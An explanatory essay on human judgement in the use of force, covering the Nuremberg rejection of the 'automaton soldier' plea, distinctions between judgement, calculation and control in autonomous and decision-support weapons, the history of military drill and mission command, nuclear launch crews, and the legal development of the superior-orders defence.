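# Human judgement and the "automaton soldier" in autonomous and human-operated weapons

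## What an automaton soldier is

An automaton soldier carries out orders to kill without judging them, without being able to refuse, and without regarding the act as his own. Defendants in United States v. Ohlendorf, which an American military court at Nuremberg decided in April 1948, claimed to have been soldiers of roughly this kind. They had commanded or served in the Einsatzgruppen, the "special task forces" that followed the German army into the Soviet Union from 1941 to kill Jews, Roma, Soviet officials and others whom the Nazi leadership wanted dead. The prosecution put the number of victims at about one million.

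The defendants who admitted taking part pleaded superior orders. They argued that a crime requires intent and that a soldier's first duty is to obey. Men who killed because their commanders told them to "had no will of their own", they said, and so could have had no criminal intent. In *The Einsatzgruppen Case*, Military Tribunal II's official record of the trial, the judges replied that a soldier's obedience "is not the obedience of an automaton". They called him "a reasoning agent" who is not expected to respond as a machine does.

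They supported this by arguing that unconditional obedience would lead to absurd results. If every soldier had to obey every command, a sergeant could order a corporal to kill the lieutenant, the lieutenant could order the sergeant to kill the captain, and the captain could order the lieutenant to kill the colonel. In each case, the killer would be blameless.

The example disproves only the claim that a soldier must obey every order. An army could make an exception for orders to shoot a superior and still require obedience to all others. So the judges added that an order is binding only if it concerns military duty (an officer can't order a soldier to steal for him) and the superior has the authority to give it in the circumstances. They accepted that a soldier who refuses to drill, salute or go into battle will suffer for it. The law of superior orders determines exactly where the duty to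 obey stops.

### Three meanings of the word

The phrase "no will of their own" combines three separate claims. The first is that the soldier never judges whether the killing is lawful or right. The second is that he cannot refuse, whatever he thinks. The third is that he regards the killing as the act of whoever gave the order, not as his own. The trial record includes cases in which some of these claims are true and others are not.

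Inability to refuse is the easiest to isolate. The judges imagined a man forced to pull a lethal lever with a loaded pistol at his head, and said no court would punish him. Such a man may understand that what he is doing is wrong but be unable to act on that judgement. The judges required the threat to be imminent, real and inevitable, and they doubted that any of the defendants had faced one. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, testified that he had kept some of the men who inwardly disagreed with the killing order away from the executions and had sent others home to Germany. His testimony does little to support a plea of compulsion. A witness said another commander had done much the same with men he considered too soft, but acknowledged that this might not have been true of every unit.

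The judges used a thought experiment to describe a soldier who could refuse an order but does not assess it. Suppose the defendants had been ordered to kill everyone with grey eyes. If the order had come out of nowhere, they would presumably have balked and called it a crime. The judges were not so sure they would have done so after fifteen years of party speeches, smashed shops and arrests directed at grey-eyed people. The men are equally able to refuse in both versions, but after years of propaganda they don't assess the order when it arrives, because they already have an answer.

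One defendant, Ohlendorf's deputy Willy Seibert, cited in court a saying of one of the Kaisers that a soldier must obey even if he has to shoot his own parents. Asked whether he would do it, Seibert said he didn't know, and the court gave him until the next morning to answer. He then said he would not, and under further questioning said he would not shoot an innocent Jewish couple in front of their children either. The judges asked why, in that case, he had taken part in the execution of other people's parents. His answers, given after a night's reflection and with a verdict pending, are poor evidence of what he thought in 1941, but they do suggest that he was able to judge such an order once somebody made him consider it.

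Of the men in the record, Werner Braune comes closest to having judged an order and probably been able to refuse it, yet disowned the act. He commanded one of the killing units in the Soviet Union, and he testified that he had inwardly opposed the order. According to affidavits in his favour, he later cancelled a Reich Commissioner's orders in Norway and released hostages, and nobody disciplined him. Such friendly affidavits need some discounting, and according to one, his reason was tactical, because harsh measures would stiffen Norwegian resistance. In the Soviet Union he released no one, and he never asked for a transfer because he thought it pointless. In his plea he kept his opinion of the killings but assigned responsibility for them to the author of the order. Orders do not always lead a man to disown his acts. Paul Blobel, another commander, told his companion as they drove past a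 long grave, "Here my Jews are buried", and Military Tribunal II took the remark as pride.

The difference matters because a remedy for one of these conditions may not help with the others. A soldier who never examines an order won't use a legal right to refuse it, and better training in examining orders won't help the man with the pistol at his head.

### Judgement, calculation and control

Human judgement about force is a person's own assessment of whether force is lawful and right in a particular case, made with the power to decide otherwise. People easily confuse it with calculation and with control.

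In a 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had created a chatbot in the 1960s, distinguished judgement from calculation by separating choosing from deciding. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary that shares the book's title, describes deciding as a computational activity, something a programmer can eventually write down. Choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in non-numerical factors such as emotions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that Weizenbaum granted that a computer might one day develop some sense of itself, and was willing to consider it a kind of animal. He still would not give it human tasks of choosing, so his objection applies however fast or intelligent computers become.

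The argument for distinguishing judgement from calculation depends on the claim that computers will always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom, which many people would dispute. But someone who rejects that claim can still treat judgement and calculation as two different things that people do. Suppose an analyst estimates that a bomb on a radio mast will kill four people in the house next to it. That is calculation, and software may well do it better. Whether four deaths are too many for that mast is a different question, which can't be answered from the estimate alone. If headquarters has set a ceiling of five and an officer approves the strike because four is less than five, he has only calculated, even though he is human.

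Control concerns what a person can make a weapon do. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States distinguished control from judgement. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement if he is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes that the system recommends. It also argued that a machine can serve a person's intentions better by taking control away. Its example was a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

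The aircraft example supports the delegation's argument less than it wanted, because no pilot means to hit the ground. Nobody has to judge what the pilot intends, whereas a decision to kill is rarely that clear. The delegation also had an interest in the argument, since it was opposing an international standard of "human control". But the button-presser is still a hard case for anyone who thinks it is enough that a human fires the weapon.

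Judgement without control is also possible. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), a person supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism, such as a communication link, for taking back control or switching the system off. If video from the weapon still arrives but commands no longer reach it, a supervisor might see a bus pull up beside the target and know that the attack has become wrong, but be unable to stop it. Her assessment is correct, but without the power to decide otherwise, it falls short of human judgement in the full sense. Her position is closer to that of the man with the pistol at his head than to the button-presser's.

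### The rules that a person has to apply

Seibert told the court that he would not shoot his parents on command, but would shell a village where they lived if the sector was decisive for the whole military situation. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, makes a similar distinction. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians but sometimes permits attacks that will kill civilians incidentally. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces the idea that necessity limits lawful force from the jurists Grotius and Vattel, through the code Francis Lieber drafted for the Union in the American Civil War, to the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977 contain much of the modern law.

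Three of its rules come up in almost every argument about targeting:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not the block of flats across the road.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Bringing down a full apartment building to kill one sniper on its roof would ordinarily break this rule.
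- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. A commander who can destroy a bridge at night, when the market beside it is empty, should not do it at noon.

Each rule involves some calculation, such as estimating the blast radius or the number of people in a building. But calculation alone is not enough to apply the rules. Proportionality is the clearest example, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

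Saxon observes that the treaties assume a human being will apply these rules, since they speak of "a man" who takes a soldier's oath, or of "a person responsible for his subordinates". This is thin evidence that the law requires a human, because the drafters of 1863 and 1949 had only humans in mind. Saxon's main argument is that human dignity requires people to make the decisions in which humanity and military necessity conflict. But he considers human involvement unnecessary in gathering and combining information, and in close-quarters combat, where behaviour is mostly automatic and instinctive. The exemption for close-quarters combat is surprising, since it covers some of the killing that soldiers do face to face.

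The United States accepts that commanders must make the legal judgements but denies that the weapon has to make any. A commander who confines a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters has already decided that everything inside is a military objective, much as he would before an artillery barrage. But a judgement about a particular case can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. The same American paper counts an attack on an authorised target as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

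### The targeting process, and the weapons and software in it

A targeting process, which soldiers and analysts often call the kill chain, involves finding a possible target, identifying it, approving the attack, carrying it out and then assessing the result. Distinction matters mainly when somebody identifies the target, proportionality matters mainly when somebody approves the attack, and precautions matter throughout.

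One person seldom does all the work of a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. One small drone therefore takes three to six people, and the commander has to rely on much of what the others tell him.

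How much of this process a machine takes over separates three classes of equipment.

With a human-operated weapon, a person launches each attack, whether from a trench or from another continent. Rifles and remotely piloted drones are human-operated. So is a Hellfire missile when an operator has identified its target, even though the missile steers itself there.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves a person to decide whether to attack. The usual example is the American military's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map of the front made by volunteers. It now also serves as a decision-support system, combining drone video, satellite data and reports from civilians.

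An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The idea is older than the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and attacks them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* reports that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, an inability they share with the automaton soldier.

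There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon's definition depends much more on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than on how advanced the technology is. The Pentagon last revised its definition in January 2023, and the White House ordered it to make an update in June 2026. The Pentagon also has two categories short of full autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets under the supervision of someone who can intervene.

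The same machine can therefore change class depending on its instructions. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in use it is semi-autonomous. Outsiders may not be able to tell which setting a force has used. Analysts have suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this. Experts also disagree about Russia's V2U drone. Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack a target unaided. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a weapon with full onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they say Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

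Bondar and Mande want to move the boundary of what counts as an autonomous weapon. They argue that software that picks targets and directs drones should count once it is capable of doing so without an operator, because the lethal decision is made in the software. On this view, a decision-support system needs only permission to act alone to become a weapon. The proposal usefully focuses on where the decision is made, but it depends heavily on the word "capable". If a commander really examines every target, software capable of attacking alone leaves more room for human judgement than a simpler system whose operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

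A target that a person clearly selected may change before the weapon reaches it. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is no longer clear that a person chose the tanks they hit, or whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be held responsible for an unlawful attack on one of them.

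## Armies that trained for unthinking obedience, and armies that asked for judgement

Eighteenth-century infantrymen carried smoothbore muskets that had to be reloaded after every shot and seldom hit an individual man more than about a hundred yards away. One soldier firing when he liked did little harm, but a few hundred firing together at close range could break an enemy battalion. Armies therefore stood their infantry shoulder to shoulder in long lines, often three ranks deep, and had them fire on command. Every man had to load at the same speed as his neighbours without knocking into them, and to stay in his place under fire. A soldier who waited for his own moment to fire weakened the volley, and one who stepped back left a hole in the line.

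### What drill did

The philosopher Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of the prison, describes the army as one of the places where modern techniques for controlling people took shape. In the early seventeenth century, he writes, people could recognise a good soldier by his alert manner, broad shoulders and strong fingers. By the late eighteenth century, armies expected to be able to make a soldier out of a peasant.

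Drill began with posture. Under a French ordinance of 1764, recruits stood with their heels, thighs, waist and shoulders against a wall until they could hold the position without it. Instructors then divided each movement into parts. An ordinance of 1766 defined four kinds of marching step, including a short step of one foot and an ordinary step of two, each lasting one second. A soldier brought his weapon forward in three stages, with a set place for each hand, the right elbow and the thumb. The Prussian regulations of 1743 prescribed six stages for bringing the weapon down to the foot and thirteen for raising it to the shoulder.

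Men learned these movements alone, then in pairs, then in larger groups. In pairs, they changed places so that each got used to having a neighbour on either side. A French instruction of 1754 divided soldiers into classes. To enter the first class, a man had to satisfy his company's officers and then the regiment's senior officers, who could turn him down for the slightest mistake.

The final element was the command, a signal with one fixed response that the soldier did not need to understand. Boussanelle, a military writer whom Foucault quotes, described the disciplined soldier's obedience as "prompt and blind" and considered the slightest delay a crime. His description is close to that of the automaton soldier. Foucault argues more broadly that usefulness and obedience grew together. He connects the change partly to the flintlock musket (his English translator writes "rifle"), which fired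 faster and more accurately than earlier guns and so made each man's skill worth developing.

Still, drill mostly made the movement of hands and feet automatic. Officers decided whom a man in the line shot at and when. Drill therefore reduced his judgement mainly by leaving him few occasions to use it, and we can infer little from this about what he thought of the killing. Foucault also relies heavily on regulations and military treatises, which are better evidence of what armies wanted than of what they got. The French tactician Guibert, whom Foucault cites, complained of training schools full of unfortunate soldiers standing in forced postures with all their muscles contracted. Scholars including Powel, in *The soldier's tale*, have questioned the military history behind Foucault's theory.

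### Frederick's machine and Kant's objection

Frederick the Great of Prussia called his army an "artful and perfect machine" in *General Principles of War*, which he wrote in 1748 and issued confidentially to his generals in 1753. He boasted that from the officers down to the last common soldier "no one talks, but all act". He also warned that losing men with two years of drill behind them could have dire consequences, because the army could not easily replace them. A popular quotation has him saying that if his soldiers began to think, not one would remain in the ranks, but it usually appears without a source, so it is poor evidence of what he believed.

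But Frederick did not trust his soldiers to obey without supervision. Half of his regiments, he wrote, consisted of mercenaries who had no bond with the state and deserted whenever they could. He told his generals not to camp near large forests, to have light cavalry circle the camp, and to make officers lead the men in formation when they fetched straw and water. If the army had to retreat, the general should hide the fact and invent a pretext that the soldiers would like, a precaution that would have been unnecessary if the men had stopped thinking. Frederick also credited his native soldiers and their officers with a strong sense of honour, and said he had seen badly wounded men refuse to leave their posts. These men obeyed, but they seem to have regarded their actions in battle as their own.

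According to a reported speech, Frederick allowed his officers more room to disagree than his men. On the eve of the battle of Leuthen in 1757, he was planning to attack an entrenched Austrian army nearly twice the size of his own. According to *On the Eve of the Battle of Leuthen*, he told his officers that anyone who disagreed could leave without reproach, and nobody moved. The German text, *Am Vorabend der Schlacht bei Leuthen*, continues with a threat to take the colours and sabres from any infantry battalion that so much as faltered. If the report is accurate, only the officers were given a chance to object, and they had to do it once, in front of their king and all their colleagues.

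Immanuel Kant, who spent much of his life as Frederick's subject, argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that states should eventually abolish standing armies because they frighten neighbouring states into an arms race, until peace costs more than a short war would. He also objected that paying men to kill or be killed seems to use them, in the usual translation, "as mere machines and tools in the hand of another (the state)". He thought this hardly compatible with the rights of humanity in our own person. He did not object to citizens voluntarily taking part in periodic military exercises to defend themselves and their country.

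This exemption shows that Kant did not object to drill itself, even if a citizen militia practised all thirteen movements for shouldering a musket. Foucault explains how an army controls a man's body, whereas Kant asks whether the state may use the man for its purposes at all. Kant's answer depends on whether the soldier has made the purpose his own. Pay is only a rough test of that, because a professional may believe in a war more firmly than a conscript who earns almost nothing.

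In *What is Enlightenment* (1784), Kant wrote that it would be ruinous for an officer on duty to debate the "suitability or utility" of a superior's command. The officer must obey, though afterwards he may criticise the army in print, as a scholar addressing the public. Kant's example does not cover an officer who thinks an order is criminal. The nearest guidance in the essay concerns a clergyman, who must resign if he finds that his church's teaching contradicts inner religion. An officer who receives an order he thinks is criminal in the middle of a battle can't easily resign.

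### Telling subordinates the aim

In October 1806 Napoleon's armies defeated the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt on the same day, and much of what remained of the army Frederick the Great had built surrendered within weeks. A group of reformers under Gerhard von Scharnhorst then opened officers' commissions to commoners, largely abolished flogging, and gave more weight to skirmishers, who fought in loose order and picked their own targets. The reformers hoped that men with a stake in the state would fight without cavalry patrols around their camp to stop them from deserting.

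Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, extended the trust in subordinates to the command of whole armies. War History Online's *Ten Famous Things Napoleon Bonaparte Never Said* traces the idea that no plan survives contact with the enemy to him. Moltke made the more restrained claim that no operation extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main body. If he was right, detailed orders soon go out of date, and the officer on the spot needs to know their purpose.

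The practice that grew out of this is called *Auftragstaktik* in German and mission command in English. A superior states the task and its purpose, sets limits and provides resources, and the subordinate works out how to do it. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to hold a crossroads until dusk so that a supply column can pass. The captain decides where to dig in. If the column takes another road, he can pull out because he knows the purpose of the order, whereas a captain told only to hold the crossroads until dusk might stay and lose men needlessly.

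But freedom to choose the means doesn't include freedom to judge whether the aim is right. Under mission command, the captain may choose his ditch, but he isn't required to consider whether the column ought to get through, or what its soldiers will do when they reach the next town. The Einsatzgruppen commanders tried at Nuremberg also had considerable freedom in organising their killings, and it didn't lead them to reject the order.

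Freedom to choose how to carry out an order has some value for human judgement, because a captain held to a rigid timetable can take few of the precautions that IHL requires. Knowing the purpose of an attack also helps him judge proportionality, because he knows what the attack would gain. But the same freedom lets him choose a crueller method if it's quicker, especially under a superior who rewards results and doesn't ask how he got them.

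### How many riflemen fired

Armies that rely on drill and armies that rely on mission command both assume that soldiers will fight when told to. But in *Men Against Fire* (1947), S. L. A. Marshall claimed that in any body of American infantry in combat, no more than a fifth of the men, and generally as few as 15 percent, had ever fired at an enemy. Marshall had been the US Army's deputy historian for the European theatre in the Second World War, and American Heritage reports that he had talked to an unprecedented number of soldiers who had seen combat.

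Jordan (2002) notes that Marshall credited at least one airborne battalion with a firing rate of 30 percent, but thought that even elite units fitted his general pattern. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, summarised other exceptions in a passage reproduced in *Killology Research Group* (2005). Soldiers usually fired specialised weapons such as flame-throwers, and crews almost always fired machine guns. Riflemen also fired much more when a nearby leader demanded it. On this account, soldiers held back mainly when they were alone with a rifle and unobserved. They may have done so out of conscience, out of fear, or because they had nobody to shoot at, and we cannot tell which from a firing rate.

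McKinnie (2016) credits Marshall with convincing the American government and military that they needed better techniques in combat psychology. His suggestion that soldiers have an innate resistance to killing later gave rise to "killology", Grossman's name for the study of killing. The US Army also replaced the distant bullseyes on its rifle ranges with man-shaped targets that popped up for a few seconds and dropped when hit. Grossman explained this as conditioning, in which a soldier who repeatedly fires at these targets and sees them fall learns to fire on sight without deliberating. Marshall later put the firing rate in Korea at about 55 percent, and Grossman put it at 90 percent or more in Vietnam. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the army had found a way to train reluctance out of its soldiers within a generation.

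The original figure has very little evidence behind it. Marshall said it came from group interviews after battles, but his papers contained no statistical analyses and no more than a couple of the notebooks from them. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, also found him unreliable about his own career. Marshall hinted broadly that he had commanded infantry in combat, but his service file shows no such command. He often claimed to have been the youngest officer in the American Expeditionary Forces of the First World War, although he received his commission only after the Armistice. These exaggerations don't prove the figure wrong, but it rests on Marshall's word because he left no count that anyone could check.

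The historian Robert Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, concluded from the Canadian experience that it is premature to extend Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he wrote about. In *Killing for their Country*, Engen (2012) went further, calling Marshall's assertion verifiably disproven and finding little support in evolutionary biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance to killing. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because evidence about Canadian soldiers can't show what American riflemen did in 1944. That evidence is still a serious problem for any theory about human beings in general. Engen adds that it does not follow that everyone, or even every soldier, can kill.

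Without a reliable starting figure, the later rates cannot show that the new training worked. The US Army's pop-up ranges also can't account for the rise that Marshall claimed to see in Korea, because the Army introduced them in the later 1950s, after that war. The remaining claims are much more modest. Some soldiers who could fire don't. Working in a crew or under the eye of a leader plausibly makes firing more likely, though Marshall's interviews are weak support for this. And armies did adopt exercises that shorten the time between seeing a target and shooting at it, whether or not their soldiers had needed them.

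Such training can stop a soldier from deliberating before he fires without making him disown the act. *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005), an essay on military ethics, accepts reflexive shooting as effective and morally permissible. It argues that soldiers who kill by reflex will probably reconsider the killing later, and that those who can't justify it to themselves will suffer enormous guilt. The essay attributes post-traumatic stress disorder to this guilt, though fear for one's own life can also cause it. But a soldier who feels guilty years later plainly regards the killing as his own act. Laboratory studies of obedience give more direct evidence of how orders affect that feeling.

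Reflex training can also teach some discrimination. An instructor can mix in targets that the soldier must not shoot, so that he learns to look for a weapon in the target's hand before he fires. This helps him distinguish a fighter from a bystander, but it doesn't prepare him to decide whether an attack that will kill six bystanders is worth making.

### Missile crews and Major Hering's question

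The American crews who launch land-based nuclear missiles train extensively in checking orders. Their missiles are human-operated weapons, since none launches until people turn the keys. Two officers sit in an underground control centre, miles from most of the missiles they control. When a coded launch order arrives, both officers decode it and compare it with authentication codes kept in a locked safe. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles and turn their keys together, using switches too far apart for one person to reach. A second crew in another control centre normally has to do the same before any missile launches.

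These checks are thorough, and they all establish that the order is authentic, which stops a rogue officer from starting a nuclear war by himself. They do not help a crew find out whether an authentic order is lawful, or whether the president who gave it is in his right mind. By most accounts, the officers do not know what their missiles will hit, so they could not assess distinction or proportionality.

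In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane* recounts that he asked his teacher privately after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". President Nixon was seriously depressed about Watergate at the time. Hering said he had assumed that checks and balances prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

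The Air Force took Hering off the course. It said a launch officer had no need to know the answer, and Hering replied that as a human being he did. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He left the service and became a truck driver.

Ron Rosenbaum, a journalist who dedicated a book to Hering, later broadened the question Hering asked in 1973. In Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he asks how a crewman can know that an order is "lawful, legitimate, and comes from a sane president". A president's sanity does not determine whether a strike is lawful, so a psychiatrist in the White House might have satisfied Hering's original question without addressing legality.

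There is a reasonable case for not letting crews decide. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that a launch order will produce a launch. Two junior officers underground have no radar picture, no knowledge of the diplomacy and only minutes to act, so their judgement of the order might well be worse than the president's. But this argument supports giving the decision to someone better informed, and it works only if that person is free to say no. In the American system, the president may consult advisers but needs nobody's consent to order a launch, so there was no check above Hering either, though he had assumed there was one.

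The Air Force did ask its missile trainees to decide in advance whether they would obey a launch order. *They did what* (2011), in the school newspaper The Kirkwood Call, reports how Steve Jonak, a former second lieutenant who became a mathematics teacher, described his time at the missile school in California. Trainees spent their first two or three days watching classified films of what nuclear weapons do. Instructors then gave them a form to sign, promising to launch a weapon if the president gave a "valid order". The Air Force removed Jonak about two weeks before the course ended.

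One man's recollection is weak evidence of how the school generally worked, but a promise of this kind suits the job. A trainee who signs it after watching the films has made a judgement of a sort by deciding to trust the president with the weapon. He has not judged any particular launch, and when an order comes, the only new information he will have about it is whether the codes match. He could still refuse to turn his key, but the Air Force has tried to ensure that its launch officers won't, partly by dismissing people like Hering before they reach the control centre.

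## When a soldier must refuse an order

In 1914 the British and American army manuals both excused soldiers who committed war crimes on orders. Lassa Oppenheim, a professor of international law at Cambridge, drafted the British rule. An enemy who captured such a soldier could punish only the person who had given the order. During the war, the lawyer Hugh Bellot objected that this would leave only the Kaiser to punish, according to *Humanitarian Law*, Lippman's (2001) history of the defence of superior orders.

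Older American case law was stricter. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed the president's instructions, because Congress had authorised seizing only ships sailing to French ports and this one was sailing from one. Later courts excused soldiers for obeying some unlawful orders, and by 1900 an American court was limiting their liability to orders whose illegality was "apparent and palpable to the commonest understanding". Lawyers now call such an order manifestly unlawful, and a soldier who obeys one cannot use superior orders as a defence.

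### From the lifeboats to Nuremberg

In June 1918 Helmut Patzig, a German submarine commander, torpedoed the hospital ship Llandovery Castle because he assumed it was carrying troops and munitions. At least three lifeboats survived the sinking. Patzig then ordered an attack on the lifeboats, which killed the people in two of them.

The Allies let Germany try its own suspects, and the case came before the German Supreme Court in Leipzig in 1921. Patzig had disappeared, so the court tried two lieutenants who had obeyed his order, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt. The judges held that a superior is generally responsible for his own orders and that a subordinate may assume an order is lawful. But a subordinate shares the guilt if he knows the order is criminal, and the judges thought everyone knew it was illegal to fire on defenceless people in lifeboats. Two former senior naval officers testified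 that men in the fleet commonly thought an officer who went too far in combat answered only to his superiors. The court replied that this did not show what the two accused had believed. It sentenced each to four years as an accessory, but acknowledged that refusing Patzig would have taken "a high degree of resolution".

Six weeks earlier the same court had acquitted another submarine commander, Karl Neumann, who had sunk the hospital ship Dover Castle and killed six of its crew. The German Admiralty had told its commanders that the British were using hospital ships in the Mediterranean for military purposes, and had ordered attacks on them, which Neumann believed were a legitimate reprisal. He waited about ninety minutes between his two torpedoes so that the sick and wounded could get off, and he reported the sinking to his superiors. His acquittal shows that the Leipzig court kept the defence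 of following orders and made an exception to it, although *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever* credits the court with the principle that following orders is not a legitimate defence.

Dithmar and Boldt served little of their sentences. Neuner (2014) recounts in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers* that both escaped, and that the court quashed their convictions in a closed session in 1928. They also received compensation for their time in detention. In 1931 the court dropped the case against Patzig under an amnesty law.

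In 1945 the Allies removed the defence of superior orders for the major German leaders. Under Article 8 of the Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, a defendant who had acted on orders remained responsible, though the judges could reduce his sentence. Bellot's objection applied with even more force here, because if every defendant could blame his superior, the blame would end with Hitler, who was dead. In their 1946 judgment the judges added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". This test could still excuse a man who obeyed with a pistol to his head, an example another Nuremberg court later described in the Einsatzgruppen case.

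In October 1945, a British military court in Hamburg tried Heinz Eck, another submarine commander, and some of his subordinates. Eck had sunk the Greek steamship Peleus and ordered his men to fire on the wreckage, where survivors were clinging to rafts. According to the ICRC's *The Peleus Trial*, the judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that no sailor can carry "a library on international law". He thought it might have been unfair to convict the subordinates if the question had needed careful legal study. But he said it must have been obvious to "the most rudimentary intelligence" that an order to kill helpless survivors was unlawful.

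One of those subordinates, the engineer Hans Lenz, had told Eck that he disagreed with the order, and had gone below. Later he came up to the bridge and saw a sailor named Schwender about to fire a machine gun. Lenz took the gun from him and fired it himself. Although he had judged the order to be wrong, he carried it out because he considered Schwender, one of the worst sailors on the boat, unworthy of doing so. The court sentenced Lenz to life imprisonment and Schwender to fifteen years.

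### What counts as obvious

In October 1956, on the eve of the Sinai war, Israeli border police killed Arab citizens of Israel at the village of Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew. The military court that tried the police said that a manifestly unlawful order is marked as if by a black flag flying above it as a warning. An order does not meet this test if only legal experts can see that it is illegal. The judges required an "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart", as long as the eye is not blind and the heart is not stony. The Military Court of Appeals described the test as an appeal to the soldier's conscience, and Israel's Supreme Court later quoted the passage when it upheld Adolf Eichmann's conviction. The convicted policemen were all free by 1960.

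In United States v. Calley, American judges disagreed about how obvious an order's illegality must be, and to whom. Lieutenant William Calley led a platoon into the Vietnamese village of My Lai in March 1968, and a court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 civilians there. Calley said that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone in the village, which the captain denied. The military judge told the jury of officers to reject this defence if a man of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that such an order was unlawful. On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued for an older test, whether a man of the "commonest understanding" would have known, because it would protect soldiers of below-average intelligence. In 1973 the majority of the Court of Military Appeals thought the choice of test made no difference, because anybody would know it was illegal to shoot unresisting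 infants. The dissenting judge wanted a new trial under the more lenient test. Calley's life sentence had been reduced to ten years by the time he was paroled in 1974.

The Rome Statute, the treaty of 1998 that created the International Criminal Court, brought the defence back to an international court in a restricted form. Under Article 33, a defendant who committed a crime on orders must meet three conditions, and failing any one of them is fatal:

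- He had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

A soldier who knows that an order is unlawful therefore cannot use it as a defence, even if most people would not have recognised that it was unlawful. A soldier who sincerely believed that a manifestly unlawful order was lawful cannot use the defence either. Article 33 also classes all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder or torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so the defence remains available mainly for war crimes committed outside such attacks.

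The Leipzig cases show how the conditions work. Neumann was bound to obey the Admiralty and seems to have believed its order lawful, so his case would depend on the third condition, whether the order was plainly illegal. Judges today could reasonably disagree about that, because an order to sink hospital ships looks plainly illegal, but this one came with an official assurance that the enemy was misusing them. Dithmar and Boldt had no such assurance about the people in the lifeboats, and the court found that they knew the order was illegal, so they would fail both the second and third conditions.

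### Whether obedience should ever excuse

Obedience is never a defence under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, but it sometimes is under Article 33 of the Rome Statute. Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, a chapter on lawyers and soldiers, cites scholars who disagree about which is the general rule. Paola Gaeta argues that customary international law, the unwritten law that states create through their settled practice, follows Nuremberg, and that the Rome Statute departed from customary law. Mark Osiel, in his 1998 article *Obeying Orders*, found that most Western democracies excuse obedience unless the order was manifestly unlawful, but he did not think international law had fully settled the question.

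The choice of rule hardly matters for a massacre, because the killers are guilty under both, but it matters for someone like Neumann. If his attack was a crime, the Nuremberg rule makes him a war criminal and leaves any mercy to the judges at sentencing. That seems harsh on a man at sea who could not check what the Admiralty told him. But the Nuremberg rule gives a soldier a reason to think about every order, whereas under the manifest illegality rule he can stop thinking once he is satisfied that the order is not an atrocity.

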